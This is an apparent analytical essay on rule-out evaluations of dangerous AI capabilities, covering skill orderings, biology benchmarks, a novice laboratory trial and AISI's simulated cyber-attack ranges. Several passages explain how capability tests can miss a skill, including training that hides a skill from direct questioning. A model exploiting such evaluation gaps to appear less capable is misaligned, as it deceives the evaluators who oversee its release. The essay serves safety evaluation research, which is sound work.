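Suppose the harder task has a difficulty of 2 and the proxy has a difficulty of 0. A model with an ability of 2 then does the harder task half the time. How often it fails the proxy depends on a:

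| Value of a for the proxy | Chance that the model fails the proxy |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 35% |

The proxy's difficulty is the same in all three rows, so an evaluator who looked only at difficulty would think the three proxies were equally good. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which uses the theory to test language models, likewise notes that when *a* is low, even some very able models fail the question. Evaluators should choose proxies with a high *a*.

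Under this theory, a model counts as a violation if it fails the proxy much more often than its results on other tasks would predict. A single failure by a strong model does not count, because the formula predicts some failures.

The simple formula assumes that a single ability explains all of a model's results. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* suggests that this assumption may be reasonable for language models, because they all start by learning to predict text from the internet. But a model trained in some other way, for example mainly on DNA sequences, might well be a dangerous exception. *ZipBench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method for shortening benchmarks, instead describes each model and each question with several numbers, so one model can be better than another at some questions and worse at others.

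Another drawback of the single-ability version, the Rasch model, is that it makes every easier task look like a prerequisite for every harder one, even if they are unrelated. An evaluator who fits the model and reads off the difficulties has therefore assumed an ordering, and can test it only by checking how well the data fit the model.

### How orderly real results are

A small part of a benchmark can rank language models in almost the same order as the whole benchmark. Huang and colleagues shortened more than 100 benchmarks, and the short versions' rankings had an average correlation of about 0.98 with the full ones. But a strong model could fail several questions that weaker models pass and still keep its place in the ranking. Such exceptions matter for an inability argument because a model that fails the easier task may still have the dangerous capability.

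In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built composite tasks with known prerequisites by combining simple tasks. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" combines putting a verb into its "-ing" form with writing a word in capitals. They tested ten models, with up to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 points during training. In 54 of 76 cases, models reached the pass mark on the composite task no earlier than on its parts. In 19 cases they reached it before passing one of the parts, and in 3 cases before passing either.

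So in 29% of cases, models seem to have gone through a stage at which they could do the whole task but failed a part of it when asked for that part alone. This figure counts tasks that were out of order at some point in training, not finished models that fail the easier task, so it isn't a miss rate. Still, models can fail to follow the ordering even when one task contains the other by design.

Skills appeared in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, when Liu and colleagues defined passing as 80% accuracy. The orders were much less similar when they defined it as a fraction of each model's own best score. Evaluators who choose the pass mark after seeing the results could therefore make an ordering look more or less consistent than it is.

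#### Easy questions that models fail

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models did better on questions people found easier, but that larger models still made mistakes on easy ones. Newer models also fail at things people find easy, as ARC-AGI-3 showed.

Evaluators could find the cause of some failures on easy questions. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a small DeepSeek model in several languages. In Swahili, the model got 4.5% of the easy questions right but 35.7% of the harder ones. It mostly reasoned and answered in Swahili on the easy questions but almost never did on the harder ones. The paper suggests that it solved more of the harder ones by switching to a language it handles better. An evaluator who used the easy Swahili questions as a rule-out test would have concluded that the model had almost no chance on the harder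 ones.

Repeating a test doesn't help when a model always fails the same questions. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, the models missed "data" and "papa" in Spelling Bee puzzles more than 92% of the time, although people find these words easily and both are clearly in the models' vocabulary. If a proxy contained many such questions, a capable model might fail every run.

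#### Two tests of the same skill

ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench are both meant to test whether a model can find what is wrong with a laboratory protocol. They gave inconsistent comparisons of two models from 2024:

| Model | ProtocolQA | BioLP-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 48% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 17% |

GPT-4o and Claude are almost level on ProtocolQA, but GPT-4o scores more than twice as high on BioLP-bench. Under the Rasch model, a difference in difficulty alone would not produce so large a gap, because the ratio between two models' odds of success is the same on every question. On ProtocolQA, GPT-4o's odds are 1.2 times Claude's. The same ratio on BioLP-bench would give GPT-4o a score of about 8.5%, half its actual score. Allowing for lucky guesses on ProtocolQA, which is multiple-choice, raises the prediction only to about 9%.

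This calculation is rough because it treats each test as a single question. Chance, or differences in how people ran the tests, might also explain part of the gap. For another model the two tests agree well. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 81% on ProtocolQA, where experts scored about 79%, and 36% on BioLP-bench, where the estimate for experts was 38%. (The experts were not quite comparable either, since ProtocolQA used scientists with doctorates and BioLP-bench used graduate students.)

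GPT-4o scores higher on both tests, so neither model violates an ordering. But if evaluators had shown that one test has a low miss rate, they couldn't assume the other does too just because it seems to test the same skill.

### Why a clean ordering doesn't prove necessity

Even if the ordering holds without exception across hundreds of models, the harder task might not require the proxy. In the algebra example from Doignon and Falmagne, no student masters integer addition without mastering either equivalent fractions or the multiplication of a decimal by a whole number, even though adding integers requires neither. Presumably students tend to learn one of the other two first.

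General capability can produce the same pattern in language models. As models are trained with more data and computing power, they get better at nearly everything and usually pass easy tasks before hard ones. Any chatbot that can prove difficult theorems can probably also write a limerick, so in a table of chatbot results, writing a limerick would look like a perfect rule-out test for theorem proving. A program that only searches for formal proofs would be an exception, but evaluators who tested only chatbots would miss it.

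The pattern may also stop holding when a developer changes how it trains models. Suppose every past model that failed a virology quiz was weak in general. A developer then tries to make a strong model safer by removing virology papers from its training data. The new model also fails the quiz, but it reasons well and may be able to use a textbook that somebody gives it, so the older models' results are a poor guide to what it can do.

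Researchers can try to separate these influences statistically. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) analysed the scores of more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks, accounting for each one's base model. They infer a causal chain from general problem-solving to following instructions, and from there to mathematics. But their statistical model is linear, so it describes how more of one ability brings more of the next on average. An AI model could still be bad at following instructions and good at mathematics.

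If every model that is strong in general also passes the proxy, no statistical method can show whether the harder task requires the proxy or the two merely improve together, because the table would look the same either way. To tell the difference, evaluators need a model that is strong in general but weak at the proxy, and they may have to make one.

### Changing the skill by training

Evaluators could take a model that can do both tasks, train it until it fails the easier proxy task, and then test it on the harder one. If the model still succeeds on the harder task, it is a counterexample to the assumed ordering.

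If the model now fails the harder task as well, that is some evidence that the task requires the proxy skill, but the training may have damaged the model more widely. Evaluators can check for wider damage by testing the model on unrelated tasks that are about as hard. If the model can still do those, the loss of the proxy skill is a more likely explanation for the failure.

The training may also hide the skill without removing it. The model might fail when evaluators ask about the proxy directly but still use the skill within the harder task. This would be a miss, because a capable model would have failed the test, but it wouldn't show that the skill is unnecessary.

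Evaluators could also start with a model that fails both tasks and train it only on the harder one. If it learns the harder task but still fails the easier one, it is a counterexample to the ordering, and a determined attacker might build a similar model by fine-tuning.

Teaching such a model the proxy skill is less informative. If the model can then do the harder task, it was missing that skill, but learning a different one might have worked too. If it still can't, the skill may be necessary but not enough.

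Some researchers define a prerequisite as a skill that helps a model learn another. Liu and colleagues describe 2023 work by Chen and others, in which skill A leads to skill B if training on A reduces the data a model needs to learn B. A model could still learn B without A, but it would need more data. This definition is useful for planning a model's training, but a rule-out test works only if a model can't do B without A.

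Other kinds of training experiments are under way. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) trains small models on material whose prerequisites the researchers control, to test whether their estimates of the dependencies predict the stages of learning. *Logic Before Language* (2026) trains some versions of a model on formal derivations before any ordinary language, and compares the order in which the versions acquire skills. An ordering that changed with the training material would be a product of how people train models, so a developer could break it by training differently.

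Failing to create a counterexample is weak evidence for the ordering if the evaluators didn't try hard. The harder task they use must also be harmless, because nobody should train a model to make weapons just to test the ordering.

### The hardest task is still a substitute

All these checks measure the miss rate for a harder task that is safe to run. The miss rate for the threat task could be much higher, as it could with a limit evaluation.

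Evaluators can choose a harder task that is closer to the threat, such as a simulated attack on a whole practice network. But fewer models will pass it, so the bound on the miss rate gets looser. If two independent models pass both the harder task and the proxy, the bound is 78%. With only one such model the bound is 95%, and with none there is no bound. By the time many models can pass a task this realistic, developers can no longer make an inability argument for those models. They could still use the results to judge weaker models, such as a small one whose weights they want to publish.

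## Biology, from knowledge questions to trials with people

OpenAI made an inability argument about biology when it released o1-preview in September 2024. Its safety policy at the time rated a model "medium" risk if it could meaningfully help experts create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, and "high" if it could enable anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create one. A "high" rating would have required OpenAI to add safeguards before releasing the model. OpenAI rated o1-preview "medium", explaining that "creating such a threat requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

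OpenAI was developing a test of those skills in a real laboratory, but it released o1-preview before finishing it. Its published evidence consisted of three multiple-choice tests. Soon afterwards, an outside analyst asked whether each test was clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory, and whether o1-preview clearly failed it.

| Test | Clearly easier? | Clearly failed? |
|---|---|---|
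| ProtocolQA | Plausibly | No: 81%, against about 79% for experts with internet access |
| Gryphon's tacit-knowledge test | Hard to tell without example questions | Unknown: about 69%, with no score for experts |
| Cloning Scenarios | No | It fell short: about 39%, against 60% for experts |

None of the three met both conditions, so together they didn't support OpenAI's claim.

ProtocolQA came closest to being a good rule-out test, and the model passed it, scoring 81% against the experts' 79%. A reader could easily have missed this because OpenAI's main chart showed 74.5%, the score of a version still in training. OpenAI gave the final model's score separately and didn't mention the experts' score, which the analyst found in the benchmark's paper.

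Even a low score on ProtocolQA might have proved little. In this test, the model has to find mistakes planted in published laboratory instructions. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, point out that a real attacker can look up the correct instructions. A model that is bad at spotting planted mistakes might therefore still be a useful guide.

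OpenAI wrote that o1-preview "non-trivially outperformed" GPT-4o on the Gryphon test, but its chart showed o1-preview scoring 69.1% and GPT-4o 66.7%. An average near 69% could also hide large differences between subjects. If the model scored 90% on one disease and 40% on another, an attacker would choose the first.

Cloning Scenarios was the only test with a clear gap between the model and experts. But the experts could break each problem into parts, while the model had to answer in one go. A novice working with the model could also break a problem into parts, as the experts could.

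The audit shows that OpenAI's tests could not establish whether its conclusion about o1-preview was right. The later laboratory trial described below suggests that it probably was. The analyst also credited OpenAI with publishing enough to make the audit possible, which other companies had not done.

### How harder tests replaced the ones models passed

ProtocolQA had itself replaced easier tests. The UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, had asked models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Experts then wrote questions whose answers were hard to find online. By 2024 the best models matched biology PhD students who could spend an hour on each question and look up anything.

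These questions tested knowledge, but laboratory work also requires finding out why an experiment failed. FutureHouse published a test of that skill, ProtocolQA, in July 2024 as part of a larger set called LAB-Bench, and models at first scored well below researchers. In an essay that August, the analyst who later audited OpenAI's tests asked readers to suppose that a model passed such a test in 2025, but o1-preview passed one that September.

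Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how evaluators saw this around the start of 2025. Lawrence Chan of METR said that companies were implicitly relying on low scores to justify their releases and that models were reaching top scores faster and faster. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

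Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes rule-out tests from *rule-in tests*, which are meant to show that a model has the dangerous capability. Rule-in tests usually require a trial with people, so Anthropic runs fewer of them. The table gives the main results for the lower of the two danger levels Anthropic tested for, which concerned help for people with basic technical training.

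| Test | Anthropic's mark | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above | Above |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human level on all four | Close on three | Reached on three |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 55% | 83% |
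| Long virology task 2 | The same | 63.5% | 72% |
| Written planning trial | Acceptable if scores rise by a factor of 2.8 or less | 1.70 | 2.53 |

The first two tests could no longer rule anything out. Every model that Anthropic compared on the Virology Capabilities Test, including the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had beaten the experts. In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, Anthropic had written of LAB-Bench that it would "no longer consider it a valid rule-out evaluation". Three months later, Opus 4 stayed below the LAB-Bench threshold only because it did badly on the fourth part, which asks about figures from scientific papers. Anthropic required human level on all four parts, but it's hard to see why somebody guiding a novice would need to be good at reading charts.

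Both models clearly fell below the mark on the weapons knowledge questions. But a model could help a novice a great deal without beating experts on four questions out of five, so missing that mark proves little. The grading was also unreliable. Anthropic reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score as 17 in one system card and 18 in the next.

In the long virology tasks, a model worked alone with software tools to complete a chain of design and planning steps. These tasks were closer to the threat than single questions. Anthropic set a lower threshold for ruling the capability out and a higher one for ruling it in, and would need more evidence if a score fell between them. It correctly wrote that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in threshold, but both of the model's scores were above the 50% rule-out threshold, so the tasks had not ruled out the capability either. Opus 4 passed the rule-in threshold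 on the first task, although Anthropic treated this only as a reason for more concern.

#### Experts and written plans

Anthropic also had biosecurity experts from the consulting firm Deloitte spend three days trying to get help with weapons development from the models, including versions without safety training. They thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process. But both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

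In the trial with people, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Every participant's plan still contained at least one critical failure.

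Unlike the quizzes, this trial included a human partner, but it still tested only writing. Anthropic called such trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real attempts, which also require practical skill, materials and persistence.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These safeguards included software that checks requests and answers for help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. Sonnet 4 kept the ordinary safeguards.

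Anthropic wrote of Opus 4 that "we cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks", but it didn't claim that the model was dangerous. Its policy requires the higher safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Passing a rule-out test proves little about whether a model is dangerous, but a developer with this policy can still act on the result, because it must add safeguards once the tests no longer show that the model is safe.

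Anthropic also read its own results cautiously. The improvement with Opus 4 was a factor of 2.53, within the limit of 2.8, but with so few participants it could easily have been higher. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the factor would have been about 2.9.

Ho and Berg found a problem with the trial's upper threshold. Anthropic had decided that a factor of 5 would mean significant additional risk, but five times 25% is 125%. If plans can't score more than 100%, no model could have reached that threshold, and the trial could not have shown that the danger was present. The problem doesn't affect the lower limit of 2.8, which matters for ruling the danger out, because that limit corresponds to a score of 70%.

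Ho and Berg compared the biology tests of eight AI companies and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make weapons. They still thought that Anthropic was largely justified, because the tests left the danger plausible. As far as they knew, four of the eight had published nothing about such tests. They complained that even the most open companies described many tests so briefly that outsiders had to take the results on trust.

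Anthropic did claim to have ruled out the next level up, at which a model could substantially help a state weapons programme of moderate size. Some of the evidence for this was thin. One test asked questions about unusual biological engineering, and its designers expected human experts to score about 10%. Opus 4 averaged 45%. Anthropic counted this as weak evidence of safety because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored about the same, 41%. The company didn't rely heavily on this test, and it warned that comparing each model with the last can hide a gradual crossing of the threshold.

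### The complaint that the tests work in only one direction

The August 2024 essay had predicted that developers would end up in this position. Its author complained that a low score on the existing tests suggested a model was safe, while a high score led to arguments. Whenever models passed a test, developers wrote a harder one. If models improved quickly, they might pass every existing test by 2025 or 2026, while many decision-makers still thought the evidence too weak to justify costly measures such as locking down a model's weights.

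The author suggested starting with a test that would settle the question, much as Karnofsky does with limit evaluations, instead of making each test a little harder than the last. In a large randomised trial, people without expertise would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have AI mentors and half only the internet. Each would get $50,000, about three months and a secure space equipped like a garage laboratory. They would have to find a method, buy equipment and learn the practical skills by themselves, and anyone who succeeded would get a large reward. An expert could watch for accidents, and a trained team working with the police could handle the most dangerous steps.

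The author admitted that people would disagree about the result, for instance about whether the success rate would have to be 5% or 50% to be alarming. One reader of the essay argued that even a low rate might be alarming, because many people could try, and each could try several times. Another asked what would follow if both groups usually succeeded. The danger would then be real, but safeguards on AI models would do little to reduce it, since people could succeed with the internet alone.

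The early tests are defensible as a quick way to screen out weak models. A developer can run a quiz in an afternoon, and if a model can't answer basic questions about viruses, nobody needs months of laboratory work to decide whether it could guide a novice. Ho and Berg, who are sceptical of the benchmarks in other ways, agree that poor scores are a good sign. Developers were probably right to be reassured when weak models scored poorly.

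But this justifies only using easy tests on weak models. The essay's complaint was that developers would have nothing ready when models passed those tests, and in biology that is largely what happened. Anthropic had funded longer studies of practical laboratory skill, but had no results from them when it had to decide about Opus 4.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The trial most similar to the one proposed began a month after the release of Opus 4, and the essay's author became one of its senior authors. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology. The other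 76 had only the internet.

The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how. The organisers also registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

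The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three of the core tasks.

| Measure | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the easiest core task, growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

On the main outcome, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it. The difference between the groups at growing cells was suggestive but not statistically significant (P = 0.059).

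After the trial, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps. At 21 of these steps, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group than in the comparison group. These later analyses are less reliable than the registered analysis, but they suggest that the models helped people get further through the tasks but didn't help many more of them finish.

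#### Why this null result is better evidence than a failed quiz

A model that fails a quiz may still be useful to an attacker who supplies the missing knowledge or doesn't need it. In the trial, participants could combine any of the models with anything they found online, use any method and try as often as they liked, so they could still succeed by working around something a model couldn't do. The assessors examined what people had made in the laboratory, so a model couldn't fail because of the answer format.

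The trial was also easier than the threat task. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and let people do the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. If mid-2025 models could guide many novices through an entire real attempt, they should also have raised the completion rate in the trial.

The trial had some difficulties that a determined attacker might avoid. Participants could work only during the sessions and couldn't ask anyone for help. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. But within the trial, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

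A more serious weakness is that few people succeeded. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27% for the same two groups. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success, and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling.

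If AI triples the odds, the trial gives a null result 27% of the time. If AI has no effect, a trial of this kind gives a null result about 95% of the time. A null result should therefore divide an evaluator's odds that AI has such a large effect, rather than no effect, by about 3.5 (95/27). It should divide the odds of a doubling by only about 1.5.

The actual counts are stronger evidence than this, because the AI group did slightly worse, which would be unusual if the models had a large effect. Anthropic had judged that the risk would be acceptable if AI improved people's results in a real-world trial by a factor of 2.8 or less. The upper end of this trial's interval is 2.62, just inside that limit. But the interval is based on nine successes in total, and one more in the AI group would have raised its upper end to about 3.1.

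Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, had raised scores on written plans by a factor of 2.53, and models of that period had beaten virologists on written questions. Yet novices who could use all the models in the trial did no better at the core tasks. This is the clearest evidence so far that a model's pass on the earlier biology tests is a poor guide to what a novice can do with it in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't tell when a model is wrong and don't know what to ask next. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the view that people learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading.

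The results published in February 2026 don't show that Anthropic's precautions for Opus 4 were unnecessary. The company had to decide in May 2025, and even with the results it couldn't have excluded a doubling.

#### Why the result covers only the models of mid-2025

The AI group began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Opus 4.1 was already six months old when the paper came out.

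A better model might change the outcome. The models of 2025 often gave people wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks, and a later model might not. People are also learning to use AI, and developers are connecting models to specialised biology software. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

Developers can't easily repeat the trial for each release. The participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of about 22,600 hours of laboratory work. Apparently nobody has published a similar trial of models from 2026. A developer could run one every six months or so, as Ho and Berg suggest, and use cheaper tests in between to judge how much models have changed.

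### Two thresholds in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic evaluated under a new version of its safety policy, which it adopted in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, a published summary of part of that model's system card, the new policy puts less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports covering all its models.

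The company still uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create, obtain and deploy *known* weapons. CB-1 is close to the threshold that Anthropic couldn't rule out for Opus 4. The higher one, CB-2, is about *novel* weapons and well-resourced teams.

In its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic judged that the model met CB-1 but not CB-2, and it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1. It has also treated smaller models as having CB-1 capabilities, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it released in September 2026 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5.

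Anthropic has therefore stopped arguing that its models are unable to help attackers with basic training, and relies on safeguards instead. Its *System Card* (1 September 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra protections that block certain biology and cyber security tasks.

No public laboratory trial shows that these models enable novices to make anything dangerous. But a developer can reasonably choose safeguards as if a model had a dangerous capability when tests no longer show that the model lacks it.

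#### What counts as reaching the higher threshold

Anthropic still argues that its models can't do what CB-2 describes, but it has changed the description. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the old wording applied to any AI able to "significantly help" attackers, while the new wording requires an AI to be able to "functionally substitute" for experts with rare skills. In its risk report, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift, but maintains that they don't meet the new threshold.

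Anthropic calls this a clarification rather than a substantive change, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database of changes to companies' documents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts that replacing rare experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about considering only that one.

The worry is justified, because the wording determines which systems count as dangerous. Suppose a team already has a competent but slow specialist, and a model lets her finish in one year what would have taken five. The model has helped the team significantly without replacing her, so it would have counted under the old wording but might not under the new one. A test that any replacement for the specialist would have to pass may be a sound rule-out test for the new threshold, but this model could fail it. Anthropic's finding that a model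 is below CB-2 should therefore not reassure anyone about the kind of help the old wording covered.

Another critic of the Mythos 5 decision argued that thresholds of this kind favour the answer "not crossed", even when developers act in good faith. A developer needs evidence that a model can help with nearly every stage of making a weapon before concluding that it has crossed CB-2, so a single stage where the model falls short or the evidence is unclear is enough to conclude that it hasn't.

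A clear failure at a stage that attackers can't avoid or get done elsewhere is a sound reason to conclude that the model lacks the capability, but the critic is right that unclear or missing evidence about that stage is not. Anthropic's rule for Opus 4 put the burden of proof on the company to show that the model was far enough below the threshold.

The critic would keep the two thresholds and add warning levels between them. Each level would depend on something a developer can measure, such as how much faster people finish a step with the model or how often a human has to correct it. The developer would decide in advance which results trigger which safeguards. This would also answer part of the August 2024 complaint, because passing a test would have an agreed consequence even when it doesn't prove the model is dangerous.

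#### The outside review of Mythos 5.1

The reviewers who questioned the computing budget for the RNA task also examined the rest of Anthropic's public evidence on Mythos 5.1. They agreed that the model was unlikely to cross CB-2 but thought the evidence would be too shallow for a more powerful model.

One concern was that the judgement depended on so few people. It came mostly from experts and non-experts who worked with the model and found that it lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and a good sense of when its technical advice was reliable. These exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts in total, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If a few experts happen to ask about the model's weak areas, or aren't good at getting its best work from it, they will underestimate what it can do.

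Such exercises also take time, which developers may not have as models improve faster. The reviewers found no new automated test for CB-2 since 28 May 2026, more than three months before the release. They urged Anthropic and others to develop tests aimed at the hardest steps in making such weapons. These tests would be easier to repeat, though developers would have to argue separately for each one that a dangerous model could not fail it.

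The reviewers were most troubled that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of these risks. Anthropic had given outside groups an early version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for other dangers, such as models acting on their own. The reviewers proposed that, at a minimum, an independent assessor should see all the private data behind the CB-2 decision, be able to ask follow-up questions, and publish a conclusion.

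## Cyber security, from single puzzles to whole simulated attacks

Evaluators can rehearse a cyber attack from start to finish, unlike a biological one, by letting the model attack a practice network. The proxy task is then an actual stage of the attack instead of a quiz about a related subject. A run needs no laboratory and can cost less than $100, so evaluators can repeat it many times. The rehearsal is safe only if the model stays inside the practice network. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and a report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both discuss incidents in 2026 involving AI agents and real systems.

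### A puzzle as a minimum requirement

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 includes results on several sets of capture-the-flag puzzles. One set has nine "pwn" puzzles, in which the model has to exploit insecure software on a remote server to gain control it shouldn't have. Anthropic wrote that consistent success on these puzzles is "likely a minimum requirement" for meaningful help with cyber operations, and called them effective rule-out tests.

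Its first reason was that finding and exploiting flaws is a fundamental skill for cyber operations, so a model without that skill is unlikely to attack alone or to help experts. Its second was that real systems are harder to break into than the puzzles, because they run more complex software, change quickly and resist repeated attempts.

The second reason supports only the claim that breaking in by this method is harder in reality than in the puzzle, not the claim that every operation involves doing so. An intruder with a stolen password may not need to, and some attackers want help with something else. The misuse attempts that Rodriguez and colleagues list include making fraudulent business emails more persuasive and finding sensitive documents in large collections of files.

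Anthropic's reasoning about its web puzzles also fits poorly with the claim. It wrote that a model with only moderate success at attacking web applications could still help attackers, because mistakes in these attacks have milder consequences for them. Opus 4 solved 12 of the 15 web puzzles but only 5 of the 9 pwn puzzles.

The claim would be false if a model did badly on the pwn puzzles but completed a realistic practice attack or clearly improved people's results in an experiment. Claude Sonnet 4 may be an example. In Anthropic's tests, it solved three of nine pwn puzzles, all three rated easy, but it also solved one of four network challenges, the type that Anthropic considered closest to real operations. The example is weak because that network challenge was also easy, taking an expert less than an hour and a half. It's also unclear whether three out of nine counts as lacking "consistent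 success", because Anthropic set no pass mark.

Anthropic counted a puzzle as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts, so the scores don't measure consistency. The four puzzles that Opus 4 never solved are fairly clear failures, since 30 failed attempts put its success rate on each below about 10%. But it could have solved each of the other five anywhere from once to all 30 times. Anthropic treated the network challenges, not these puzzles, as its key indicators of catastrophic risk.

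The difficulty ratings can't establish an ordering either. In a set of reverse-engineering puzzles, where the model has to figure out how a finished program works, Opus 4 failed both medium puzzles but solved the only hard one. Solving the medium puzzles was therefore not a prerequisite for solving the hard one.

### Choosing the expensive stages

Finding a previously unknown flaw can take experts months. For bottlenecks like this, Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring how much a model helps the attacker, including how much it shortens the attack, raises the success rate and makes the attack easier to repeat against other targets. They compare this to measuring inflation with a basket of goods, where the goods are typical attacks.

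If evaluators estimate what each stage of an attack costs, they can use a model's failure at one stage to work out the most it could save an attacker, even if they can't show that the model is useless to attackers. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, of which $70,000 goes on finding and exploiting a flaw. A model that can't help with that stage can save the attacker at most $30,000, even if it makes every other stage free. If the stage had cost only $10,000, the same failure would leave a possible saving of $90,000.

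This limit disappears if the attacker can skip the stage cheaply. An attacker who can buy a working password for $500 doesn't have to spend $70,000 on a flaw. Evaluators therefore need to know the price of both the stage they test and the cheapest alternative.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from around the start of 2025, on 50 unpublished puzzles. It solved 6 of the 10 simplest, 4 of the 28 rated medium and 1 of the 12 rated hard. They concluded that the models of the time mainly made attackers faster and let them attack more targets, without giving them fundamentally new abilities.

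### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI built The Last Ones, a practice company network of about 20 machines in four sections, to test whether models can carry out a whole attack. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, which include exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to another. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

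AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports AISI's first result for GPT-5.5, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

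| Model | Reported | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later figure | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |

Ten runs are too few to measure these rates well. A model that finishes 40% of the time would finish three or fewer of ten runs about 38% of the time, and six or more about 17% of the time. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, and this is better evidence that it had improved. For Opus 4.6, ten failures show only that it would finish less than about 26% of the time. A success rate just below that might be enough for an attacker who can pay for several runs.

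Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps in total across its first ten runs. The three finished runs account for 96 of them, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6. There may be a difficult stretch just after the middle where models get stuck, with most of the runs that got past it reaching the end.

Small changes in a model's reliability at each step greatly change how often it completes all 32. If the steps were equally hard, a model that succeeded at each one 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its runs, and a model that succeeded 98.4% of the time would finish 60%. At 90% per step, a model would look highly capable when tested on each step separately, but it would finish only about 3% of its runs. A model that can't do one unavoidable step will never finish, however good it is at the other 31.

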